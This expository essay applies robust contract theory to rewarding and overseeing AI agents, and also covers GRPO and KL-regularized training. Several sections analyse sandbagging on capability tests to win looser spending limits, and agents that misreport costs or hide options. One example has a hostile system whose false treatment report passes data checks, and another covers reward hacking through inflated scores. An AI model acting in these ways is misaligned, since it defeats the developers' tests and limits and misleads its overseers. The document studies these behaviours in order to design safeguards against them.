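A team has a free-rider problem, however, because each member bears the full cost of its effort but receives only part of what that effort adds. Suppose two workers split their output equally. Each spends 4 and together they produce 12, so each is left with 2. If the first worker finds a free shortcut that cuts joint output to 5, it takes the shortcut because 2.5 is better than 2. The second worker now receives 2.5 for work that costs 4, so it stops. If the job needs both workers, output falls to zero.

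Dai and Toikka show that the team has a positive guarantee only if its known actions remain worthwhile after their costs are adjusted upward. With an equal split, each worker acts as if its own cost were doubled. The workers' combined cost is 8, but the adjusted cost is 16, which is more than the 12 they produce. Zuo shows that, when the shares must add up to one, the lowest possible adjusted cost is the square of the sum of the square roots of the individual costs. Here that is (2 + 2)² = 16, so no other split would help.

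Zuo also considers a team whose members do not know how output varies around its average. Every member's effort is essential, and output is uncertain at every level of effort except zero. If even one member's contract is not affine, zero effort is the only outcome that is an equilibrium under every possible distribution. A non-affine contract does not tie average pay to average output, so for any positive level of effort, some distribution makes a member's average pay flat around that level. The member can then work a little less without losing pay. A real team might still work, since its members may have a good idea of the distribution they face, but without that knowledge they cannot count on any positive level of effort.

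### When the agent can keep searching

In Carroll's model, the agent chooses one action and accepts the result. Durandard, Vaidya and Xu (2025), in *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search*, let the agent try one project after another and hand over a single result. The principal knows only one of the projects. An AI agent that drafts several solutions and submits one searches in this way. Here, a debt contract, which gives the principal everything up to a threshold and the agent everything above it, does better than any fixed share.

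Suppose the known project yields 100 at a cost of 4, and the agent gets a 20% share. The agent might first find a free result worth slightly more than 80. Going on to the known project would then raise its payment by slightly less than the cost of 4, so the agent stops and the principal gets about 64.

With a debt of 96, a result of 80 pays the agent nothing, so the agent has no reason to stop there. The known project pays the agent 4, exactly what the project costs, and the agent breaks the tie in the principal's favour by doing it. The principal gets 96, the entire surplus. If the agent instead finds a free result worth 97, it keeps 1 and the principal still gets 96. Durandard and colleagues show that a small adjustment to the contract removes the need for the tie-break at almost no cost to the principal.

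The same debt contract would be useless in Carroll's model, because the agent could choose a free gamble with a small chance of yielding 200, and the principal would usually get nothing. An agent that can keep searching may try this gamble too, but if it fails, the agent can still return to the known project. The principal therefore doesn't have to worry about reckless gambles, only about the agent settling too early for a safe, mediocre result.

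In general, the threshold r₀ for a known project with cost c₀ solves

c₀ = E[max(y − r₀, 0)],

so the agent's average payment from the known project exactly covers its cost. Other contracts can achieve the same guarantee, but all of them pay nothing for results below the known project's surplus. If the principal knows several projects, it usually cannot secure the entire surplus, but the best contract still includes some debt.

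### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A common objection to Carroll's approach is that it makes the principal prepare for surprises that no sensible person would expect. A manager might be unsure what an employee can do but still be able to rule out many possibilities. Durandard and colleagues add that altering the set of possibilities in natural ways is likely to change the best contract, as happened when they introduced search.

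Carroll replies that a linear contract is still best if the principal uses a bound on cost to rule out unexpected actions that are highly productive but low-cost. The principal also needs to consider only one extra action, not an enormous range of abilities. Real decision-makers may be unable to write down or solve their full problem, so they may settle for a contract that performs reasonably well across a range of rough models, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. Carroll considers this "fuzzier story" perhaps closer to the truth than literal worst-case planning.

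These replies address the complaint that the agent's abilities are absurdly large, but not the complaint that the principal usually knows something about which surprises are possible. The example with outputs between 95 and 105 shows that such knowledge can make a pass mark better than any share. The theorem is therefore most persuasive when the principal has little basis for ruling out surprises.

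The farmer's case shows how much the best contract depends on what the landowner knows. The last column is for a farmer whose only options turn out to be careful work, light work and doing nothing.

| What the landowner knows | Best contract | Landowner's average income |
|---|---|---|
| All the farmer's options and how harvests vary | 50 for a harvest of 140, otherwise nothing | 75 |
| All the farmer's options, but only their average harvests | One-third of the harvest | 66.7 |
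| Some of the farmer's options; there may be others | Half the harvest | 50 |

Carroll's warning about models in which the principal knows everything applies to the first row. That landowner's best linear contract is a one-third share, but the theorem supports neither the restriction to linear contracts nor the resulting share.

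## Is it better to test the agent's capability before setting its reward?

If the agent has a known action that yields 100 at a cost of 4, offering it a 20% share guarantees the principal 64. A test that revealed the agent's other actions would let the principal tailor the contract. If the agent also had a free action yielding 80.1, the principal could offer a share close to zero and keep about 80. If it had only the known action, the principal could offer 4% and keep 96.

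Carroll proves that this knowledge raises the principal's guarantee whenever the best share is above zero. His proof has two cases, depending on the cost of the surprise action. If it costs at least 2, which is half the known action's cost, a 20% share secures the principal at least 72. If it costs less than 2, the principal can treat it as a known action and set the share for it, which secures at least (√90 − √2)², or about 65.2.

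The exact figure is higher. Seeing the agent's actions before setting its share raises the guarantee from 64 to about 73, as a construction by Kambhampati and colleagues shows. In this example, the worst set of actions for the principal contains a free action that yields about 73, one that yields 80 at a cost of 0.3, one that yields 90 at a cost of 1.7, and a continuous range of others up to the known action. To get more than 73 out of the agent, the principal has to raise its pay, and the extra pay uses up all the extra output, so even a principal who knows this set can't keep more than about 73. No set is worse, because drawing the share at random from a suitable distribution gives the principal at least about 73 on average against every set. For each set, then, at least one share gives that much, and a principal who has seen the set can choose it.

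### Letting the agent choose from a menu

Carroll proves that a principal who can't see the agent's actions can't improve the guarantee by offering several contracts in the hope that the agent's choice will reveal those actions.

Suppose the menu contains the 20% share and a second contract that pays 8.5 plus 10% of output. An agent with only the known action takes the share, because it nets 16 from the share and 14.5 from the second contract. An agent that also has the free action yielding 80.1 takes the second contract, because it nets 16.51 from that contract and 16.02 from the share. The principal then gets 63.59 instead of the 64.08 it would get under the share.

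For the general proof, call the menu's guarantee G, and let w₀ be the contract that an agent with only the known actions would pick. Carroll shows that w₀ alone guarantees at least G. Suppose w₀ guaranteed less than G.

1. There would then be some surprise that the agent prefers to its known actions under w₀, and that leaves the principal less than G.
2. Offer the menu to an agent that has this surprise. By picking w₀ and using the surprise, it can earn more than the known actions could earn it under any contract on the menu. So it will use the surprise, whichever contract it picks.
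3. It will pick a different contract only if that contract pays at least as much for the surprise as w₀ does.
4. The output is the same either way, so the principal keeps no more than it would under w₀, which is less than G. But G was supposed to be the menu's guarantee.

Carroll left open whether menus help a principal who can also randomize. Kambhampati and colleagues show that they don't. The agent ends up with a single contract from whichever menu the principal draws, and no contract earns more than 73 against the hardest set of actions. Randomizing over single shares already guarantees 73. By the same reasoning, a principal who can randomize gains nothing in the worst case even from seeing the agent's set of actions, though it still gains in more favorable cases, such as the one where it could keep 96.

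### Claims that the agent has to prove

Carroll's menu doesn't require evidence of capability, so an agent with only the known actions can pick a contract meant for a more capable agent. Step 2 relies on this.

Suppose instead that the principal offers 21% to any agent that demonstrates the free action yielding 80.1, and 20% to everyone else. An agent whose only unknown action is this one will demonstrate it. At 21%, the known action nets the agent 17 and the free action about 16.8, so it takes the known action and the principal keeps 79. But an agent that also has a free action yielding 81 can demonstrate only the weaker one, collect the 21% share, and then use the stronger one. The principal then gets 63.99, slightly less than the 64 it could guarantee without a test. So this scheme does not improve the guarantee, and Carroll's proof does not show whether a more sophisticated one could.

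*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies AI agents that can hide their capabilities. An agent's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can take, its beliefs, and the information it will receive about the situation. The designer doesn't know the agent's type but assigns probabilities to the possible types. One type can pose as another only if it can pass every evaluation the other can, so an agent can hide a capability but can't fake one.

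The designer first commits to a rule that turns each report the agent could make into a recommendation and a reward for every action. A reward of minus infinity amounts to a ban. The agent then makes its report, which might be a test score, a track record or its behaviour during training. After that, it learns more about the situation and acts. The rule must make it worthwhile for the agent to report honestly and to follow the recommendation. It must also deter the agent from misreporting and then disobeying, by hiding an ability during testing and using it afterwards. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer loses nothing by considering only rules under which the agent reports honestly and follows the recommendation.

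They also give a test for whether rewards can produce a desired pattern of behaviour. If the evaluations allow a circle of types, each adopting the next one's report, to make a net gain, no rewards can keep them all honest. A similar test for obedience uses pieces of information in place of types.

Bergemann and colleagues allow an AI system's "preferences" to be shorthand for consistent behaviour, so assuming that a system has them is a weaker assumption than it may sound. A system can also behave strategically without understanding that it is being tested, because repeated retraining can favour systems that misbehave only when oversight is weak.

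### When a capable agent poses as a weak one

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which language models did worse after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of a capability. In their own model, a developer tests an AI agent and then decides how much to let it do.

For example, suppose an AI agent buys supplies, and the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The agent knows the right amount but wants to overspend by a fixed sum, its bias. The developer can only set a spending limit, and its loss is the square of the difference between actual and right spending. The limit matters only when the agent wants to exceed it, and the best limit equals the average right amount in those cases. For an agent with bias b, the best limit is 100 − b.

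The agent is equally likely to be a weak model, which can manage purchases of up to 90, or a strong one, which can manage up to 100. Only a strong model can pass the harder test, but it can also fail on purpose. In the table, one model has a bias of 10 and the other a bias of 40.

| | Strong model less biased | Strong model more biased |
|---|---|---|
| Best limit for the weak model | 60 | 90 |
| Best limit for the strong model | 90 | 60 |
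| Average loss if the developer knows which model it has | 417 | 417 |
| Average loss with one limit of about 71 for both | 468 | 468 |
| Average loss if the test score selects between the two limits above | 417 | 552 |

When the strong model is less biased, testing works perfectly. The strong model has no reason to fail the test, because that would only tighten its limit, and the weak model can't pass to earn the looser one. When the strong model is more biased, it fails on purpose to get the looser limit of 90. To prevent this, the developer must not set a tighter limit for a high score than for a low one. Its best option is then a single limit for both models, equal to 100 minus the square root of the average squared bias, so the test adds nothing.

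Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of capabilities. They also show that when models in the middle of the range are the most biased, the developer does best by setting one limit for them and looser limits for the most capable models, which can prove that they are above the middle.

These results assume that the developer already knows how bias varies with capability, so a capability score also reveals bias. A real developer would have to learn this some other way, and a mistake could do harm. A developer that wrongly expected stronger models to be more biased would skip a useful test. Setting a tighter limit for stronger models would give them a reason to sandbag.

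### Why the two theories can disagree

Carroll's menu theorem concerns payments: for any given action, an agent that chooses a better-paid contract gains exactly what the principal loses. Permissions can benefit both sides. If a strong model has little bias, raising its limit from 60 to 90 benefits the model and also reduces the developer's loss, so the developer can reward a high score without making itself worse off. If the strong model is more biased, a looser limit still benefits the model but increases the developer's loss. A single limit is then best, much as a single contract is in Carroll's model.

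The developer in the spending example also cares about the average loss, whereas Carroll's principal cares about the worst case. When the strong model is less biased, a single limit of 60 produces a loss of 747 with the weak model and 267 with the strong one. Testing can't reduce the loss with the weak model, because 60 is already the best limit for it. A developer who cared only about the worst case would therefore see no benefit in testing, even though it would cut the loss with the strong model from 267 to 87. Bergemann and colleagues leave it to future work to make their theory robust, in Carroll's sense, to uncertainty about what the agent can do.

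Their model also has only one round of testing. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends it to ongoing relationships in which an agent's reports and behaviour affect its later permissions. The extension separates what an agent can do from what the designer authorizes it to do, so the designer can widen an agent's access in stages even if its abilities stay the same.

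### Agents that choose what to disclose

Sometimes the principal can't use an option unless the agent reveals it. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) studies an agent that can conceal feasible options but can't invent them. The principal can check any option it sees and then decides what to do. More capable agents have all the options of less capable ones, and sometimes more.

Suppose an engineer has a basic design and may also have a better one. The firm's preferred plan is worth 5 to the engineer if they have only the basic design but 3 if they also have the better one, so they would keep quiet about the better design. The firm does best by promising the engineer the same payoff in both cases, somewhere between 3 and 5. In general, Gan and Li find that over any range of capabilities, the principal either acts as if it knew everything or gives the agent no extra reward for better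 proposals. The principal gains on average when agents are more likely to have more options, but the agents may not.

An unsuspecting principal can do much worse. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) studies a principal who takes the disclosed actions to be the whole list and designs the most profitable contract for them. If the principal can't verify costs, an agent that produces 100 at a cost of 4 can claim that the work costs 99, get paid 99, and keep 95. By raising the claim to 100, the agent can take the entire surplus of 96. If the principal can verify costs, the agent must incur whatever cost it discloses, but it can still waste effort to look inefficient. Deng and Li prove that the agent can then secure at least 1/e, about 37%, of the largest possible surplus.

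Carroll's rule doesn't fully protect against this, because the share it sets depends on the known action's cost. If the agent persuades the principal that the cost is 64 instead of 4, the rule gives the agent an 80% share, and the principal keeps 20 instead of 80. A test that measures output but not cost would not detect this deception.

A test can also miss misalignment. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a designer who asks an AI system which patients to treat, without knowing whether the system's goal is to help or to harm. The designer gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it and loses 1 for treating one who does not. If 40% of patients need treatment and the designer can't tell which, the designer does best by treating nobody, for a payoff of 0.

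Now the designer gives the system a patient attribute that splits the population into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. An honest system reports this, for an average payoff of 0.4. But a hostile system could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report passes any check against the historical data. The designer then treats the entire larger group, none of whom need it, for a payoff of −0.6.

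Fudenberg and Liang's designer can't detect such a lie, but can limit the damage by choosing what information to share. If 25% of patients need treatment and the system is given only an attribute that 1% of patients have, it can cause needless treatment of at most that 1%, but it can also do little good. When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, each extra patient whose treatment the system can influence adds equally to the possible gain and the possible loss. The designer should then give the system enough information to identify everyone who needs treatment if they put more weight on the best case, and no information if they put more weight on the worst case.

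## What does the result say about rewards that cost the designer nothing?

A landowner who raises the farmer's share keeps less of the harvest, but a developer gives up nothing by raising a training reward, because the reward is only a number that the training algorithm uses. Checking an answer may be expensive, but it costs the same whether a correct answer scores 1 or 1,000. Bergemann and colleagues therefore treat rewards for AI agents as free and unlimited in size. Rewards can also be negative, so limited liability does not apply.

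Only someone who controls the training has this freedom. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, expect different companies to host interacting AI agents. They object that methods which rewrite every agent's reward function assume unrealistic control and ignore the cost of the changes. Their principal makes nonnegative payments and tries to spend little. They test this in a simulated game where two agents collect coins on a grid, each earning five times as much from coins of its own colour. For the same total subsidy, payments chosen by a learning program produced considerably more welfare than a simpler, hand-written scheme.

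### No best share

For the action that yields 100 at a cost of 4, a share α guarantees an average output of at least 100 − 4/α. A principal who pays the agent out of this output keeps only part of it, but a developer who rewards the agent with free points keeps all of it. The developer can also set α above 1, because the points don't come out of the output.

| α | Guarantee if the principal pays | Guarantee if the reward is free |
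|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 92 |
| 1 | 0 | 96 |
| 10 | not possible | 99.6 |

The middle column peaks at 20%, but the last column keeps rising towards 100, because a free reward involves no expense to weigh against the agent's incentive.

A developer may still have a reason to choose a particular α. If the cost of 4 is computing that the developer pays for, the developer wants the highest E[y] − c, and α = 1 ranks actions by that difference. A larger α would lead the system to spend more on computing than the extra output is worth. This reason for choosing α = 1 comes from the developer's own costs and doesn't depend on unknown actions.

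Negative rewards don't give a developer the benefit that negative payments would give Carroll's principal. Without a floor on payments, the principal could sell the project to the agent for 96 and collect the entire surplus. A developer who subtracts 96 from every reward collects nothing, and the system still ranks its options the same way.

### What the size of the reward still does

Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π(a) is the trained model's probability of giving answer a, and π₀(a) is the reference model's, the KL divergence is the average of ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise.

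With a penalty of β per unit of divergence, training maximises

αE[y] − β·KL = α(E[y] − (β/α)·KL).

This is the identity for a linear contract, with the KL penalty in place of the agent's cost. Only the ratio α/β affects which model is best, so multiplying α and β by 1,000 makes no difference.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best model in a few lines. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero:

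αy(a) − β(ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × e^(αy(a)/β).

Suppose a question has two possible answers, worth 1 and 0, and the reference model gives them equally often. The trained model then gives the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−α/β)), which is 73% when α/β is 1 and 99.3% when it is 5. The same formula appears in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026). If the reference model instead gives the better answer only 1% of the time, a ratio of 5 raises this to 60%. Small preferences also compound over a long task. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and the ratio is 1, a trained model that faces the same choice 20 times is about 2,000 times as likely as the reference model to choose the better answer every time.

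*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. With α = 1 and β = 0.001, an answer that scores 0.01 more than an equally likely one becomes about 22,000 times as probable. The paper also points out that two answers with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, however large the reward. If the reference model gives one correct answer 90 times as often as another, so does the trained model. The paper proposes adding to the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives.

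Some developers set β to zero, which removes the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the penalty keeps a model close to the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and that this is not a concern when a rule-based check scores maths answers. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and maths problems, was trained without it because the two graphics processors used did not have enough memory to hold a reference model as well. Without the penalty, always giving the best answer is optimal for any positive α, so the size of the reward can affect only how training reaches that optimum.

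### Training methods that remove the scale

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer.

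If four answers produce outputs of 100, 80, 60 and 40 and each is rewarded with its full output, GRPO gives them advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Rewarding each answer with 20% of its output gives rewards of 20, 16, 12 and 8, and the advantages stay the same. *ViRA* (2026) proves that multiplying a group's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

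The effect of α therefore depends on where the KL penalty is applied. *OpenSearch-VL* (2026) notes that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, includes the penalty in the reward, while GRPO applies it separately. The ratio α/β still sets the balance under PPO, but under GRPO α drops out before the penalty is applied, so a developer who wants to change the balance has to change β.

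Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the weight of each question. Suppose a model answers two questions eight times each, and gets one answer right on the hard question and four right on the easier one. A correct answer then has an advantage of 2.65 on the hard question and 1 on the easier one. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because questions that are almost always or almost never answered correctly get extra weight. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the average, which makes the two advantages 0.875 and 0.5. It also stops dividing each answer's update by its length, which had reduced the penalty for long wrong answers.

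According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), when answers are either right or wrong and groups are large, the division makes GRPO in effect maximise 2 arcsin √p, where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. Dr. GRPO maximises p itself. Under GRPO, an improvement from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%. So normalising removes the scale of the reward but also changes how much weight training gives to improvements at different values of p.

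A third variant, DAPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, since groups with no spread provide no training signal. Bay and Yearick find that 44% of groups of eight are all right or all wrong on a set of about 216,000 maths problems.

Dropping the division is not clearly an improvement. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) reports that the division has repeatedly made training more stable and data-efficient. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved on the hardest questions while Dr. GRPO stalled. Without the division, α affects the size of each training step, much like the learning rate, and again affects how much the reward counts relative to a separate KL penalty.

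### Penalties inside the reward

A penalty for length is usually part of the reward itself, so the algorithm normalises value and penalty together, which leaves their relative weight unchanged. For example, suppose a long answer is worth 100 and incurs a penalty of 25, and a short one is worth 70 and incurs a penalty of 2. The rewards are 75 and 68 with α = 1, and 25 and 33 with α = 1/2. In a group of just these two answers, GRPO gives the higher reward an advantage of 1 and the lower one −1, so training favours the long answer when α = 1 and the short one when α = 1/2. These are the farmer's figures for careful work and the easy crop, and α has the same effect in both examples.

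*MO-GRPO* (2025) treats this dependence as a problem, because rescaling one part of a summed reward can reverse which answer GRPO reinforces. It therefore normalises each part separately before adding them. In the example, the long answer then gets 1 for value and −1 for brevity, and the short one gets the opposite, so they tie at any α. *GDPO* (2026) also normalises each part separately, which keeps different combinations of scores distinct, and then normalises the total across the batch of questions. Both methods stop a reward with a large range from dominating the others. But if a developer had set the length penalty to match the real cost of computing, normalising would undo that match unless they reapplied the weights afterwards.

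Even ordinary GRPO preserves a penalty's relative weight only within a group. Suppose all eight answers to a question are correct and one is a single token shorter than the other seven, so their rewards differ only in the length penalty. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that, however small this difference is, the shorter answer gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, the same as if one answer were right and seven wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, rather than the group's, would keep the advantages small.

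### Why the shape still matters

Suppose an AI system can produce an output of 60 for certain, or take an even chance of 130 or 0. The gamble averages 65, so any reward proportional to output favours it. A reward for reaching a pass mark of 50 favours the certain output, because the gamble passes only half the time. Changing the size of either reward does not change which option it favours.

A developer might well want the sure 60, perhaps because a failure would lose a customer. In that case, 130 and 0 do not measure what the results are worth to the developer. If the better result is worth only 110, the gamble averages 55, and a reward proportional to true worth favours the sure result. The argument is for a reward that is linear in value to the developer, which may differ from sales or the number of tests passed.

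A large bonus does not make up for a badly placed pass mark either. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, whose known action yields 100 at a cost of 4, gets a free bonus of 2,000 points for any output of 50 or more. It would abandon that action for a costless one that yields 50 slightly more than 99.8% of the time, so the developer is guaranteed an average output of only about 49.9. A linear reward that also gives 2,000 points for an output of 100 guarantees an average of 99.8.

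### When is a substitute reward safe?

Developers often train on a substitute for the reward that would capture what they want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when this is safe. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise one reward while lowering the other, and unhackable otherwise. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order.

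Their main theorem is that if the set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable must be equivalent. In an open set, every action's probability can be adjusted slightly, in any state, without leaving the set.

The three outputs above show why. The pass mark gives 130 and 60 the same score and gives 0 a lower one, so it never reverses the true ranking of two certain results. But if the system can randomise, it can choose an even chance of 130 or 0, which averages 65. This is better than a certain 60, but the pass mark ranks it lower.

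The general proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum. The quantities summed are discounted totals of how often the policy takes each action in each state, and the weights are the rewards. In the space of these totals, each reward function has one direction in which value rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises one value and lowers the other, and in an open set that step is available. If the directions are the same, one value is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so both reward functions rank policies the same way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem again by a related argument that also covers mistaken predictions about what actions will do.

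The theorem applies when there are finitely many states and actions, every state is reachable, and the reward depends only on the current state and action. It needs no particular assumption about how actions lead from one state to another. The theorem still holds if we consider only good policies, because the set of policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best contains an open set. It also holds if we consider only nearly deterministic policies.

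If the set of policies is finite, however, a reward can be safe even though it omits part of the true value. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Rewarding only the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot either cleans each room or doesn't. Rewarding only the attic is unsafe, because the robot would prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms. But if the robot can also clean the attic with probability one-half, rewarding the attic and the bedroom becomes unsafe too. That reward gives the new policy 0.5 and cleaning only the kitchen 0, although their true values are 0.5 and 1.

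Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, some non-trivial, non-equivalent substitute reward is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition that the policies' totals must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any reward that gives them different values either ranks them as the true reward does or reverses that ranking.

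Language models do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions, even though they choose words at random. A model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts to continue, so it cannot adjust every probability independently, and the policies it can represent do not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that only some infinite sets of this kind allow a safe substitute. The theorem therefore does not prove that every imperfect reward for a language model is hackable, though it gives little reason to expect otherwise.

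### How this compares with Carroll's theorem

Both theorems favour linear functions because a nonlinear one can make some gamble score too well. The gamble comes from actions the principal does not know about in Carroll's model, and from small changes in probability in the work of Skalse and colleagues.

Carroll's theorem and the one by Skalse and colleagues use different standards of safety, and Carroll's best contract fails the stricter one. With a 20% share, the agent prefers a free action that yields 81 to the known action, which reverses the principal's ranking by output and makes the pair of reward functions hackable. Carroll's theorem allows such reversals but limits the loss of average output, in this case to 20. Skalse and colleagues show that a reversal exists, but not how large it is or whether training would find it.

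They acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a policy that is excellent in reality but scores badly, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, even though training on the score is unlikely to produce such a policy. They recommend training a policy on learned rewards in a controlled setting, then testing it before deployment.

### Looser standards

The definition can be relaxed to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for an AI system's predictions of what its actions will do. It counts a reversal only if the two policies differ in value by more than a tolerance ε under both the true model and the predicted one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of at most δ in the predicted probabilities, no such reversal can occur if the system plans fewer than about √(ε/δ) steps ahead. For a tolerance of 0.1 and an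 error of 0.001, that is 10 steps.

Under a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts in part of its analysis, a substitute reward must correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and it is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose a reference model produces 130 a quarter of the time, 60 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 47.5. A model that always reaches the pass mark of 50 averages at least 60, so the pass mark is not hackable under this definition, although Skalse and colleagues would call it hackable.

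A third approach limits how hard the developer optimises. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that as optimisation gets stronger, true value either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. For example, suppose 80% of a reference model's answers are wrong and score 0, 19% are right and score 1, and 1% are worthless but fool the scorer and score 2. With a KL penalty, the trained model's answers would be:

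| α/β | Wrong | Right | Fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| 3 | 9% | 44% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11% | 88% |

The share of right answers peaks once, at a ratio slightly above 2, because true value rises and then falls as the score increases. If true value rose and fell several times, its average could too. The developer gives up nothing directly by raising α, but going from a ratio of 2 to 5 replaces most of the right answers with worthless ones, while the average score rises from 0.9 to almost 1.9.

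## What happens when the reward depends on a measurement of value?

Carroll's principal pays a share of what the agent really produced. A landowner can weigh a harvest, but a developer training a coding system mostly sees whether the code passes some tests, and a client who commissions research mostly sees a write-up. The reward then depends on a measured value m, which may differ from the true output y:

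m = y + e.

Here e is the inflation, the amount by which the measurement exceeds the output. A program that only recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers scores as well as a working program, but its entire score is inflation.

The calculations below extend Carroll's argument to this case and are not theorems from his paper. They show what a fixed share guarantees, but not that a fixed share is still the best contract.

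### When inflation is free

Suppose the principal pays αm. The known action again yields 100 at a cost of 4, and its measured value is accurate, so it still gives the agent U₀ = 100α − 4. An unknown action can inflate its measured value by any amount up to L, at no cost to the agent. The agent will take such an action only if αE[m] is at least U₀. The principal is left with the output minus the payment:

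E[y] − αE[m] = (1 − α)E[m] − E[e] ≥ ((1 − α)/α) × U₀ − L.

The first term on the right is the old guarantee, so the new guarantee is lower by L, the largest possible inflation. With a 20% share it is 64 − L, which reaches zero when L is 64. The worst unknown action is then a free one that produces 16 but measures as 80. The agent earns 16 from it, as much as it nets from the known action, and the principal pays out everything the action produced.

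Changing the share does not help, because L is subtracted from the guarantee at every α. A developer who pays nothing for rewards still loses L, with a guaranteed average output of 100 − 4/α − L, or 35.6 at α = 10 and L = 64. If the maximum score is 100 and an agent can reach it by cheating while producing nothing, the developer is guaranteed nothing at any α. Skalse and colleagues showed that, under broad conditions, an imperfect reward must rank some pair of policies wrongly. L limits how much output the developer can lose to such a mistake.

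Inflation does much less harm if the agent can also inflate the measured value of honest work. Suppose the principal knows that the agent can always add 64 to its measured value, even when it does the known job. That job then has a measured value of 164 and leaves the agent 28.8. To compete, a free shortcut needs a measured value of at least 144, so it must produce at least 80, and the principal keeps at least 80 − 28.8 = 51.2. A grader who adds 64 to every score therefore costs the principal 12.8 instead of 64. The loss is usually larger when tests are used to grade code, because a working program can't score more than full marks.

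### When inflation costs the agent something

Faking a result may take effort, or bring a penalty if somebody notices. Suppose each unit of inflation costs the agent at least k. For any action the agent is willing to take,

αE[y] + αE[e] − kE[e] ≥ U₀, so αE[y] ≥ U₀ + (k − α)E[e].

Multiplying by (1 − α)/α and then subtracting αE[e] from both sides gives the principal's payoff:

(1 − α)E[y] − αE[e] ≥ ((1 − α)/α) × U₀ + (k(1 − α)/α − 1) × E[e].

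As long as the last bracket is not negative, inflation cannot push the principal below the old guarantee, however large it is. That requires k(1 − α) ≥ α, or

α ≤ k/(1 + k).

At k = 0.25 the limit is 20%, which is also the best share, so the principal keeps the guarantee of 64. At k = 0.1 the limit is 1/11, or about 9%, and the guarantee drops to about 51. At k = 1/24 the limit is 4%, and the guarantee drops to 0.

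Any share below k is safe if the agent can always remove the inflation from an action, because inflation then costs the agent more than it earns. The stricter limit also covers actions whose real output and inflation can't be separated, such as a sales campaign that attracts some loyal customers and many who soon cancel. With k = 0.1 and a 10% share, the agent nets 6 from the known job. A campaign that produces 60 and inflates its results by 540 would pay the agent 60 and cost it 54, so the agent would also net 6, but the principal would get nothing.

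If the principal can bound inflation, it may be worth offering a share somewhat above k/(1 + k). With k = 0.1 and inflation of at most 20, the best share is about 14% and the guarantee is about 54.

Costly inflation also means that a larger α is no longer always better for a developer whose rewards are free, as it was when the reward depended on true output. The next table assumes that k = 0.1 and that inflation can reach 64.

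| α | Guarantee if the principal pays | Guaranteed output if the reward is free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 20 |
| 1/11 | 50.9 | 56 |
| 0.1 | 47.6 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 25.6 | 48 |
| 1 | −64 | 38.4 |
| 10 | not possible | 36.2 |

The last column now has a peak, at α = k. A larger reward makes the agent care less about every cost relative to its score, and that includes the cost of cheating. (If the largest possible inflation cost the agent less than 4 in total, less than the known job itself, a larger α would still raise the guaranteed output.)

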